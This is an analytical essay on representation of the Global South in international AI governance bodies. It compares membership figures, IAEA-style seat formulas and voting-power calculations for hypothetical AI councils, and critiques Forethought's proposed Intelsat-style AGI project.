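Although open accession looks like the fairest method because it keeps no country out, much depends on what a country gains by signing. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which leaders of other countries could endorse at any time. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds.

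The president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, 11 of them in Europe, signed the appeal at its launch. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries represented, and no Latin American or Caribbean leader signed. Five of the 20 countries belong to the Group of 77, but three of those, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are rich. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was on the list. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal creates no agency and sets no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate both.

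Support for the appeal grew through the autumn, and by 20 November 32 states and the European Commission backed it, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Leaders from 31 countries had met online in late October to discuss the next steps. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that they agreed to have experts from interested states look at possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Governments without experts to spare could sign the appeal but cannot take part in drafting what comes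 next.

France started another open call on 9 November, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Its first backers were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). No African or Latin American government was among them. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. In the same message, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the call's principles (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A company in Lagos that wanted to sell software in Europe would then have to accept principles that its government had no part in writing.

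China instead founded an organisation by treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China first proposed it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a press release on EIN Presswire, names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, the signatories include ten African and twelve Asian states, as well as Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela.

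By head count, this is the most Southern of the AI bodies with limited membership, with ten African members against one in the institutes' network. But China proposed it and will host its headquarters. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a sympathetic report written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes the plan as a contribution "from a Chinese perspective". The ten African governments presumably knew this when they joined, and perhaps did so because nobody had offered them a founding place elsewhere. Kazakhstan signed both the Chinese agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, so states need not choose between them.

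The US-China arrangement on AI incidents is the narrowest case, since it includes only two governments. Other countries still have an interest in it, because what the two governments tell each other about a runaway system may affect how soon anyone else hears about that system.

### The 118 states outside

In September 2024 the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General had appointed the year before, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN: the OECD principles, the G20 principles, a statement by G7 ministers, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations from the Global Partnership on AI, the Bletchley summit and the Seoul summit. It found that 118 states, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the seven. Chesterman puts the number at about a hundred.

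In response to this finding, the same experts proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and the General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. All UN members can take part, so every member now has at least one forum on AI.

The Dialogue is only advisory, however, and it did not open the seven older initiatives to anyone. The newer groups have also left most countries out, as the table shows.

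| Body | Members | From Africa | From Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes (2024) | 9 states and the EU | 1 | 0 |
| UN scientific panel (February 2026) | 40 individuals | 8 | 4 |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (July 2026) | 29 states | 10 | At least 3 |
| Finnish-Norwegian appeal, at launch (September 2026) | 20 states and the European Commission | 2 | 0 |
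| US-China arrangement (September 2026) | 2 states | 0 | 0 |
| Paris call, at launch (November 2026) | 6 states and 10 companies | 0 | 0 |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 193 states | 54 | 33 |

In late November 2026, at most 77 different states belonged to the institutes' network or the Chinese organisation or had signed either of the two calls. The true number is probably lower, because this count assumes that every signatory the press has not named is a country missing from the other lists. At least 116 of the UN's 193 members were therefore in none of the four, or at least 98 if the EU's participation counts for all its member countries. These figures are not strictly comparable with the advisory body's 118, because it counted a different set of seven initiatives and two of the four here are only appeals. Still, two years of new initiatives have not obviously reduced the number of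 states outside.

### Experts who serve as individuals

The UN's scientific panel has no seats for states, so it avoids the question of which ones to include. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might bias them. They write an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses. Their findings don't need approval from governments or UN officials.

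More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to the panel in an open call between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and the Secretary-General chose 40. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members were chosen first for expertise, and then with regard to the mix of disciplines, regions, sexes, and developed and developing countries, along with nominations from governments. No more than two members could have the same nationality. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. In March the panel elected Bengio and Ressa as its chairs.

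The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each member's nationality. The panel's makeup by UN electoral region compares with the UN's membership as follows.

| Regional group | UN member states | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |

The Western group, which here includes the United States, Israel and Türkiye, has about one panel member for every two states, while Africa has about one for every seven. Asia is also underrepresented by population, as the 40 members include one Indian and two each from the United States, Germany and China. Still, Africans make up a fifth of the panel, compared with a tenth of the institutes' network, and many Southern governments supported the list. The panel's open call and deliberate regional balancing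 produced a more representative membership than the network's invitations did, but one well short of proportional.

Members do not always work in the country or region they come from. Of the eight Africans, four work at universities in Europe or North America (Princeton, ETH Zürich, Luxembourg, and Dalhousie in Canada). Another runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and two teach at African universities, in Pretoria and at Makerere in Uganda. Some members from other regions also work abroad, including an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a scientist from Saint Kitts and Nevis at a university in St Louis.

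Critics can fairly say that a professor in New Jersey is a weak substitute for one in Dakar, who would train students there and be easy for ministers to consult. But researchers who emigrated still know places and languages that most of their colleagues don't, and a government in Dakar could not have put a frontier AI specialist on the panel if none had stayed in the country. Having experts serve as individuals can also be a disadvantage for a Southern government, because it cannot instruct them. For example, an African scientist on the panel is free to conclude that African governments have misjudged a risk.

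### The atomic agency's board

Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as reported in News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors is more relevant to the question of seats than its inspectors, whom people usually have in mind when they make this comparison. The formula for board seats combines technical capacity with regional quotas.

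The Board's 35 members are chosen in two ways. Under Article VI of the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced state from any area that has none of the ten. In practice this adds three countries: Argentina or Brazil for Latin America, South Africa for Africa, and Australia for South-East Asia and the Pacific. These thirteen serve one-year terms and can be designated again.

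The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The Statute reserves five of these seats for Latin America, four each for Africa and Western Europe, three for Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for the Far East and for South-East Asia and the Pacific. The last two seats move among the African and Asian areas.

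Seven of the Board's 22 elected seats are European, which leaves fifteen for everyone else. Adding the designated seats of India, South Africa and either Argentina or Brazil gives the South eighteen of the 35 seats, or nineteen with China. As with the Security Council, this is a generous count that can include rich countries, so the South's bare majority is not always real. But no member has a veto, and a state with no nuclear industry can be elected. Burkina Faso, which has no nuclear power station, served from 2023 to 2025.

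The formula has other features that would suit AI. The Board makes its designations every year, so it regularly reviews which states qualify. The Statute also counts producing nuclear raw materials, such as uranium, as part of being advanced in nuclear technology. The founders of an AI body could similarly give weight to producing cobalt and other minerals used in computing hardware, which would help the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa. The developers' home states would probably object that a country can mine these minerals without understanding the technology made from them.

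One drawback is that the sitting Board decides which states are the most advanced, and its decision can be political. In 1977 it dropped South Africa, then under apartheid, and designated Egypt as Africa's leading nuclear state, although South Africa's nuclear industry was much larger. Few people would regret that decision, but it departed from the technical criterion. In other years the list has hardly changed. South Africa has held Africa's designated seat for most of the period since apartheid ended, while other African states take turns in the four elected ones. An AI board on this model would give Africa a secure place and make one African country its standing representative.

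Choosing the ten would also be harder in AI than in nuclear technology. Dozens of countries run nuclear reactors, so they can be meaningfully ranked, even if the order is disputed. In frontier AI, two countries are far ahead, and the next eight places would go to states with much weaker claims, such as Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. A smaller technical group, perhaps two to four states, would reflect the field more accurately and leave more seats for regions. Opposition would come from the states that narrowly missed a place in the group.

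### Writing the rules first and opening the door later

Some governments prefer to settle the rules in a small group and invite others afterwards, as happened with international tax. In 2015 the members of the OECD and the G20 finished a package of fifteen measures against companies that shift their profits to low-tax countries. The following year they opened the work to everyone through the Inclusive Framework, whose members take part on what the OECD calls an equal footing. To join, a country had to accept the 2015 package, carry out its four minimum standards, let the other members review its performance, and pay an annual fee. More than 140 countries and territories have joined.

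This approach is attractive because a few dozen governments with similar tax systems could finish a complicated text in about two years, which 140 would probably not have managed. A late entrant also benefits, because it has the same formal standing as France or Japan in everything that comes later.

The objection is that countries that join late inherit the existing rules. A country that joined in 2017 had an equal say in the next agreement, but it had to promise to respect fifteen measures it had no say in. The early members had also chosen which problem to address. They set out to stop companies from avoiding tax, while many poorer countries cared more about which country has the right to tax a multinational.

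Later events support both sides. In October 2021, 136 of the framework's 140 members accepted a 15 per cent minimum tax and a plan to move some taxing rights to the countries where customers live. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused, so a member could say no. Small economies won a lower threshold, under which a company would owe them tax once it earned €250,000 there instead of the usual €1 million, but that part of the deal has never taken effect. Equal footing evidently did not satisfy the governments that had joined late. In November 2023 African governments took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a committee voted by 125 to 48 to begin work on a tax convention, against the opposition of the United States and the EU countries. Equal footing also did not hold the United States, the strongest member, to the common terms. In January 2026 the framework's members agreed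 to spare multinationals with American parents from the main minimum-tax rules.

The Paris call could become an AI version of such a club, since it already has a small first group and is open to new members. If Macron's condition on market access took hold, it would lack only equal footing for later members. To avoid that complaint, a club could promise in its founding text to reopen the rules once it reached, say, sixty members. Early members might not agree, because they would give up some of the advantage of going first. Without such a promise, a Southern government's best moment to join is before the text is final, when it knows least about whether the club will matter.

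### A seat without staff

Nsengiyumva's claim that inclusion without capacity is ceremonial has become common in these debates. It implies that a government that cannot send specialists, pay for their travel or consult experts at home will gain little from its seat, however it got the seat. If so, the arguments over quotas and tiers are mostly irrelevant.

Kenya's record in the institutes' network seems to fit this pattern. The three papers by members that AISI presented in 2026 came from Singapore, Canada and France. But Australia, Japan, Korea and the United States do not appear among the authors either, so this is weak evidence about Kenya. The network's meeting places are stronger evidence. Its members have met in San Francisco, San Diego, Seoul and, according to the Australian government, Vancouver, all long and expensive flights from Nairobi.

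Staff matter most in drafting. Contributors to the report by Zeng and colleagues for the World Internet Conference include a Brazilian university, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and an Arab telecommunications organisation, but the writing group came entirely from institutions in China. Although this was a think-tank report, not a treaty, the division of labour resembles penholding in the Security Council.

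However, a vote can be worth a great deal even to a government with no specialists. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average while it held an elected seat, and rose more in years when the Council mattered most. A seat therefore brings some influence, but a government may use it to get money rather than to change the text. A poor country on an AI board might similarly trade its vote on a testing rule for a data centre. Its government could reasonably call that a success, although the rule would be no better suited to its people.

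Small states have sometimes changed the text of international agreements. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of 39 island and low-lying coastal countries, pressed for years to limit global warming to 1.5 degrees, and in 2015 governments wrote that limit into the Paris Agreement as a goal to pursue. Many of its members had delegations of only a few people, so they divided the work, borrowed lawyers and scientists, and spoke together. Their example has limits, because a temperature goal is simple to state and the islands could point to published climate science. An argument over the pass mark for a chemical-weapons test of an AI model is harder to follow, and the data may be secret.

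Expertise therefore matters a great deal for writing rules and much less for blocking or trading them. Regional institutes like those Adan and colleagues mention could provide it to several governments at once, as the island states' shared advisers did. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres said there that the UN's capacity-building network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions. It is unclear whether any of these centres could check a frontier developer's test results.

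Whether a country gets its vote before or after it builds its institute may be decisive. Under tiered membership on the model of Adan and her co-authors, the institute comes first. The founders of the IAEA gave elected seats to countries without reactors, so those governments had a reason to train people who could use the seats. A ministry of finance is more likely to pay for five AI specialists if the country already has a vote that they can inform.

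## How votes are counted

A government may have a seat and the staff to use it, but its vote may still never change a result. A voting power index measures how often a member's vote turns a losing side into a winning one. This is a better measure of influence than counting votes, which would give the Security Council's ten elected members twice the combined power of its five permanent members, since each has one vote.

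### The Shapley-Shubik index

The best-known index of voting power comes from the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. They proposed it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) as a way to check a voting rule in advance, because the rule's mathematics can hide a bias that its drafters neither noticed nor intended.

If members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, the decisive member is the one whose votes first give the supporters enough to win. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is decisive. Each order has exactly one decisive member, so the indices of all members add up to 100 per cent.

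Suppose three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. If the states join a coalition one at a time, the first never has enough votes, and the second always brings the total to at least 51. Each state comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power, including the one with 2 votes.

For the Security Council, take the literal reading of Article 27, under which a resolution needs nine votes including all five permanent members. Colombia, an elected member in 2026, is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members have joined before it. If fewer have joined, Colombia's vote isn't enough, and if more have, the resolution didn't need it. The calculation has four steps:

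1. Colombia must be ninth to join. It is equally likely to have any of the fifteen places, so the chance is 1 in 15.
2. The eight members ahead of it could be any eight of the other fourteen, which gives 3,003 possible groups.
3. Only groups with all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members count. There are 84 ways to choose three from nine, so 84 groups qualify.
4. Colombia's index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.19 per cent.

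The ten elected members together have about 1.9 per cent of the power. The five permanent members share the remaining 98.1 per cent equally, so each has 19.6 per cent, about 105 times as much as Colombia. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) uses a different algebraic method and gives almost the same total for the permanent members, 98.15 per cent.

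The same calculation for the smaller Council that existed before 1965 gives the permanent members 98.7 per cent of the power, so adding four elected seats reduced their share by only about half a percentage point. More elected seats would let more governments take part, but on this measure they would hardly change the permanent members' power over decisions.

### Abstention and other ways of counting

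The calculation ignores abstention by permanent members, which the Council has not treated as a veto since 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2014) recalculated the members' power with abstention included in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*. They used the Banzhaf index, which counts the combinations of yes votes that pass a resolution but would fail if a given member changed its vote, regardless of the order in which members join.

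On the literal reading of Article 27, 848 combinations of yes votes pass a resolution. Any permanent member could defeat all 848 by changing its vote, while an elected member could defeat only 84. When these counts are scaled so that all members' shares add up to 100 per cent, each permanent member has 16.7 per cent of the voting power and each elected member has 1.7 per cent.

Felsenthal and Machover then let permanent members abstain, treating yes, no and abstention as equally likely. Elected members still had two choices, because their abstention has the same effect as a no. A permanent member's share fell to 10.4 per cent, and an elected member's rose to 4.8 per cent. They call the assumption of equal chances for the permanent members debatable. The assumption implies that only 4 per cent of proposals pass, whereas the Council adopts most of the drafts it votes on because members negotiate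 beforehand.

The table compares these results with the Deegan-Packel index, which counts only the smallest winning combinations and divides the credit equally among their members.

| Index | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik, no abstention | 19.6% | 0.19% | 105 to 1 |
| Banzhaf, no abstention | 16.7% | 1.7% | 10 to 1 |
| Deegan-Packel, no abstention | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 to 1 |
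| Banzhaf, with abstention | 10.4% | 4.8% | 2.2 to 1 |

Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, points out that critics of a voting rule have a reason to pick the index that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters a reason to pick another. A critic who says a permanent member has a hundred times Colombia's power is relying on one model and on a literal reading of Article 27 that the Council abandoned long ago. Still, all the indices rank permanent members well above elected ones, and none includes the advantages of drafting texts or warning privately of a veto.

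The indices also assume that no government is more likely to side with one member than with another. When *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) excluded alliances that quarrelling parties would never form, the parties' shares of power in a legislature shifted considerably. Rivalry between the United States and China could similarly shift members' shares of power in an AI body.

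Finally, the indices measure how members share power, which is a poor guide to whether a body can act. In a body of 193 states with equal votes, each state has 1/193 of the power under both simple majority and unanimity. Yet the body could pass a testing rule every month under simple majority and might never pass one under unanimity.

### One state, one vote

The General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 97 least populous UN members make up a bare majority but together have fewer than 300 million inhabitants, less than 4 per cent of the world's population. They include Monaco, Norway, Samoa and Singapore, so they are unlikely to vote together against everyone else. But because states with so few people could form a majority, it is hard to present equal votes for states as democracy among people.

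Votes in proportion to population would help only part of the Global South. Africa has 28 per cent of the UN's members but only about 19 per cent of the world's people, so it would lose influence. India would gain the most, and Caribbean states would have almost no weight. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose suggested a compromise, with weights proportional to the square root of population. India, with more than 500 times Jamaica's population, would then have about 23 times its weight. Penrose reasoned that one citizen's chance of deciding a national vote shrinks with the square root of the electorate, which assumes that citizens choose their governments freely.

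Another objection is that large powers can buy the votes of small states. American aid to a country rises when it wins a seat on the Security Council, which suggests that this already happens. The International Whaling Commission, where every member has one vote, is a more direct example. In 2001 a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told Australia's public broadcaster that Japan used diplomacy and aid to win support in the commission. His agency denied buying votes.

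If each member of an AI body had one vote, a powerful government that wanted a lenient testing rule could offer a few poor members data centres in exchange for their votes. Weighted voting would reduce the need for such deals, but only because the powerful government would start with more votes. Requiring separate majorities in several regions would protect poor states better, since that government would have to win enough votes in each region.

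The most serious objection to equal votes is that the leading states may not join a body that uses them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that powerful states accepted equal votes in the General Assembly but made sure its resolutions would not bind them. They also accepted equal votes in the earlier world trade system, where members mostly negotiated and could easily leave. By this account, powerful states tolerate equal votes as long as the votes have little effect.

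The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. This is Forethought's main example of a leading state staying out. Its overview, which Forethought calls a rough note drawing partly on conversations with language models, says the United States wanted weighted voting and did not get it. That account is too simple. The US government signed the 1994 agreement that revised the seabed rules and guaranteed the country a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, but the Senate has never approved membership. A voting concession may therefore not be enough to bring in a state whose legislature dislikes the body itself.

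The United States does not belong to the Authority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters, without the Authority's approval. The United States could similarly ignore an AI body's tests while its companies kept selling their models worldwide.

### Consensus

Many organisations avoid counting votes. The World Trade Organization normally decides by consensus, which means a decision passes if no member at the meeting formally objects. Any of its 166 members can therefore block a decision, and a poor country has the same legal power to do so as the United States.

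Some governments find it hard to use their power to block decisions. A government that cannot send someone to every meeting consents by being absent, and one that objects may face pressure over aid or trade. The United States can object more freely, and for years it refused to allow new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

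Large members can also change the rules by leaving a body and forming a new one. As Forethought describes, the big trading powers created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s by leaving the earlier trade agreement and signing a new treaty. Other countries, some of which complained of coercion, had to accept the new obligations or lose their trade benefits with those powers. Owners of frontier chips could do the same to a consensus-based AI body by offering chip access only to countries that joined a replacement.

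Forethought also cites a survey of about a thousand delegates to some fifty international organisations. Delegates tended to rate organisations with consensus rules as less able to solve problems. These ratings are opinions, and consensus may be more common where the problems are harder. Still, tests for frontier AI need frequent revision, so slow decisions would be a bigger problem here than in most fields.

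### Votes weighted by money

The International Monetary Fund openly gives its richer members more votes. Each member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the total, plus votes in proportion to its quota. The formula that guides quotas gives half its weight to the size of a country's economy and the rest to its openness to trade and finance, the variability of its foreign receipts, and its reserves. Governments negotiate the actual quotas, and China's is far smaller than the one the formula produces.

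The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. The Fund's Articles of Agreement require 85 per cent of the votes to change quotas, and 85 per cent of the votes plus three-fifths of the members to amend the Articles. The United States can block either alone, and no other country can. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14 per cent, slightly too little to block either. In 2010 governments agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it.

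*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the Fund's Board of Governors, gives a formula for the Shapley-Shubik index of one large member among many very small ones. If the large member has a share *w* of the votes and decisions need half, its index is *w*/(1 − *w*). With 16.5 per cent of the votes, the United States would have about 20 per cent of the power. But the study advises against using the index for such bodies, because earlier research found that it understates the largest member's influence.

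Weighted voting can suit any country that contributes money. China has more than a quarter of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in 2016, so it can block decisions that need three-quarters of them. Forethought thinks weighted votes would be acceptable among Western allies, but acknowledges that states may accept them only in lending institutions or where members contribute a lot of money.

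An AI body might weight votes by compute instead of money. This would be hard on poor countries, because those without chips would have almost no influence over the terms on which they could buy them. Basic votes would help only if they made up a much larger share of the total than the Fund's 5.5 per cent.

### Double majorities

Under a double majority, a decision must pass two separate counts. The rule prevents either rich or poor states from deciding alone, and two environmental funds have long used it.

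The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Governments restructured it in 1994, after developing countries objected to the World Bank's control of its pilot phase. Its founding Instrument gives developing countries 16 of the 32 council seats, developed countries 14, and the countries of central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union two. Members try to reach consensus. If they have to vote, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of donors that gave 60 per cent of the money.

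The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries carry out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Executive Committee has fourteen members, seven from developing countries and seven from donor countries. If the committee can't reach consensus, its terms of reference require a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, including a majority of each group. If all fourteen vote, a decision needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a decision. Because the groups are the same size, each member has the same voting power, 1/14 of the total.

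Countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals the Protocol first covered, so the double majority evidently did not stop its fund from working. But the United States wanted the treaty, and companies soon had substitutes to sell. AI regulators would face companies that see no substitute for their main product.

The Council of the European Union usually needs 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, although a proposal that misses the population count still passes unless at least four states vote against it. If the whole world adopted that rule, India and China, with about 35 per cent of the world's people, could block almost any proposal by voting with two other states. The Seabed Authority divides the 36 members of its council into chambers, which Forethought describes as the largest consumers of the relevant minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining,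 the main exporters, and developing states. Decisions on substance need two-thirds of the council and no majority against them in any chamber. The first three chambers have four members each, so three investors can stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

### An invented council of 24

Suppose governments created an AI council with 24 members, made up of the four states with most of the world's compute and twenty elected members. A decision would need votes from more than half of each group, which means at least three of the four and eleven of the twenty.

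The members again join in random order. The small group reaches a majority when the third of its four members joins, and the large group when the eleventh of its twenty joins. Whichever of these two members joins later is decisive. The four can be placed among the 24 positions in 10,626 equally likely ways. In 6,765 of these, the third of the four joins after the eleventh of the twenty. The four therefore have 63.7 per cent of the power, or 15.9 per cent each, and the twenty share the other 36.3 per cent, or 1.8 per cent each.

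An elected member of this council would have a voting power index nearly ten times that of an elected member of the Security Council. Each privileged state would be about nine times as powerful as an elected member, compared with 105 times on the Security Council. No state would have a veto, because blocking a decision takes two of the four privileged states or ten of the twenty elected members. If the Global South held at least ten elected seats, its governments could block any decision by voting together.

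On the Banzhaf index, each of the four has about 9.0 per cent of the power and each of the twenty about 3.2 per cent. The four together have 36 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on the other index. On both indices, each of the four has more power than each of the twenty elected members, but the indices differ on which group has more power in total.

Shapley and Shubik noted that when it becomes easier to block a measure in one part of a system, that part's share of the power generally rises. The founders of an AI council could therefore shift the balance of power by changing a voting threshold, without changing the seats. The table shows the effect of different thresholds in the group of four, with the threshold for the twenty held at eleven.

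| Votes needed from the four | Power of each of the four | Power of each of the twenty | Members of the four needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.5% | 3 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 1.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 1 |

Requiring all four would restore the veto and leave the twenty elected members with less than a tenth of the power. If decisions instead needed three of the four and fourteen of the twenty, each elected member's share would rise from 1.8 to about 3.0 per cent, and seven elected states could block a decision. Southern governments that mainly want protection from compute rules would do well to ask for this higher threshold, but it would make strict testing of frontier systems harder to get for governments that want it.

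The size of the privileged group matters just as much. The United States and China have the strongest claim to special treatment, but if they were its only members, a double majority would give each of them a veto and 35.7 per cent of the power, because more than half of two is two. The group needs at least three members to avoid giving any one of them a veto.

These results would change if the United States and China always voted on opposite sides. Reaching three of the four votes would then require both of the other states, so each would have a veto in practice, despite having the least compute. Southern governments therefore have reason to care who gets the third and fourth places, especially if one might go to a country such as India.

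The United States might not accept such a council. It could block a decision if one other member of the small group, perhaps an ally, joined it. Without that support, the council could vote to investigate an American company, and a government that rejects central control of AI would probably see that as a reason to stay out.

### The Intelsat model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a very different design, based on what the United States might accept. Several governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would also set rules, and members would agree not to train models above a certain amount of computing without its approval.

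Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964. The organisation built the first global system of communications satellites. Votes depended on use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of them. New members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

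The United States still could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the budget and the choice of satellites, needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days, some of those decisions needed only another 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

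Forethought's AGI project would have nine founding members: the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries important to the chip industry (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). All nine are rich countries outside the Global South.

Voting power would depend on ownership. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained large models without permission nor attacked members. Half of that would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. States, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only states could vote.

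Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Its Shapley-Shubik index for those decisions would be 100 per cent, and every other member's would be zero. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block such a decision. Forethought's main examples of major decisions are the goals given to the AI, deployment, and the release of a model's weights, the files that would let others run it.

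The draft treaty at the end of the proposal has a longer list of major decisions, adding the choice of company to build the AI, intellectual property, exclusion of a would-be member, a non-member's standing, enforcement, and amendments. But it drops the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The list does not include changes to the computing threshold above which members need approval, so the United States could apparently make those changes alone.

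The two-thirds rule may also be weaker than it looks, because some equity might never carry votes. Companies cannot vote with equity they buy, unsold equity carries no votes, and the draft is unclear on whether countries outside the project can vote with their reserved share. The table shows how this affects the American share of the votes.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Two-thirds without allies? |
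|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

Forethought probably intends the American share to be 52 per cent throughout, since its summary gives that figure. A treaty would have to make this explicit, for instance by defining two-thirds as a share of all the equity. The nine founders could then still just reach two-thirds on their own, with 67 per cent.

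The Global South would get very little equity. If every UN member were in good standing, African countries together would have about 2.3 per cent of the equity from the reserved share. India, which would gain most from the half distributed by population, would have about 0.9 per cent. The project's board would admit only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, so even India and China would have to invest to join. Forethought says the largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much, 1 per cent would cost $10 billion, about two-thirds of Rwanda's annual economic output.

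Forethought bases its defence on feasibility. The United States already dominates AI, and Forethought argues that the most likely alternative to a joint project is one the United States controls completely. Allies would share costs, supply talent and secure the supply of chips. They would also have some bargaining power, since the Netherlands, for example, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips. Forethought thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more exposed to deadlock in the Security Council.

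Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, concedes in a footnote that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population. It adds that the arrangement may still be the best available if the project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less influence. The author has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

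Excluded states would probably repeat Pakistan's complaint in the Security Council that decisions are made in a handful of capitals. Nine capitals would make the decisions in this project, and one of them could make most decisions alone. The founders would also decide which countries were in good standing, and countries that lost that status would lose all AI-related trade. Poor countries in good standing would get cheap access to some models and a share of the profits, which could be worth more to them than a vote in a body that the United States ignored. But they would have no vote on whether they kept these benefits.

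The feasibility argument depends heavily on which terms the United States would refuse, which nobody has tested. Governments that open negotiations by offering it 52 per cent are unlikely to find out whether 45 would have been enough. The choice of founders is also open to question. Forethought includes countries with power over the chip supply chain but leaves out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose cobalt the industry uses. Makers of lithography machines are much harder to replace than cobalt suppliers, but the Congo could reasonably ask for a better place than a tiny reserved share.

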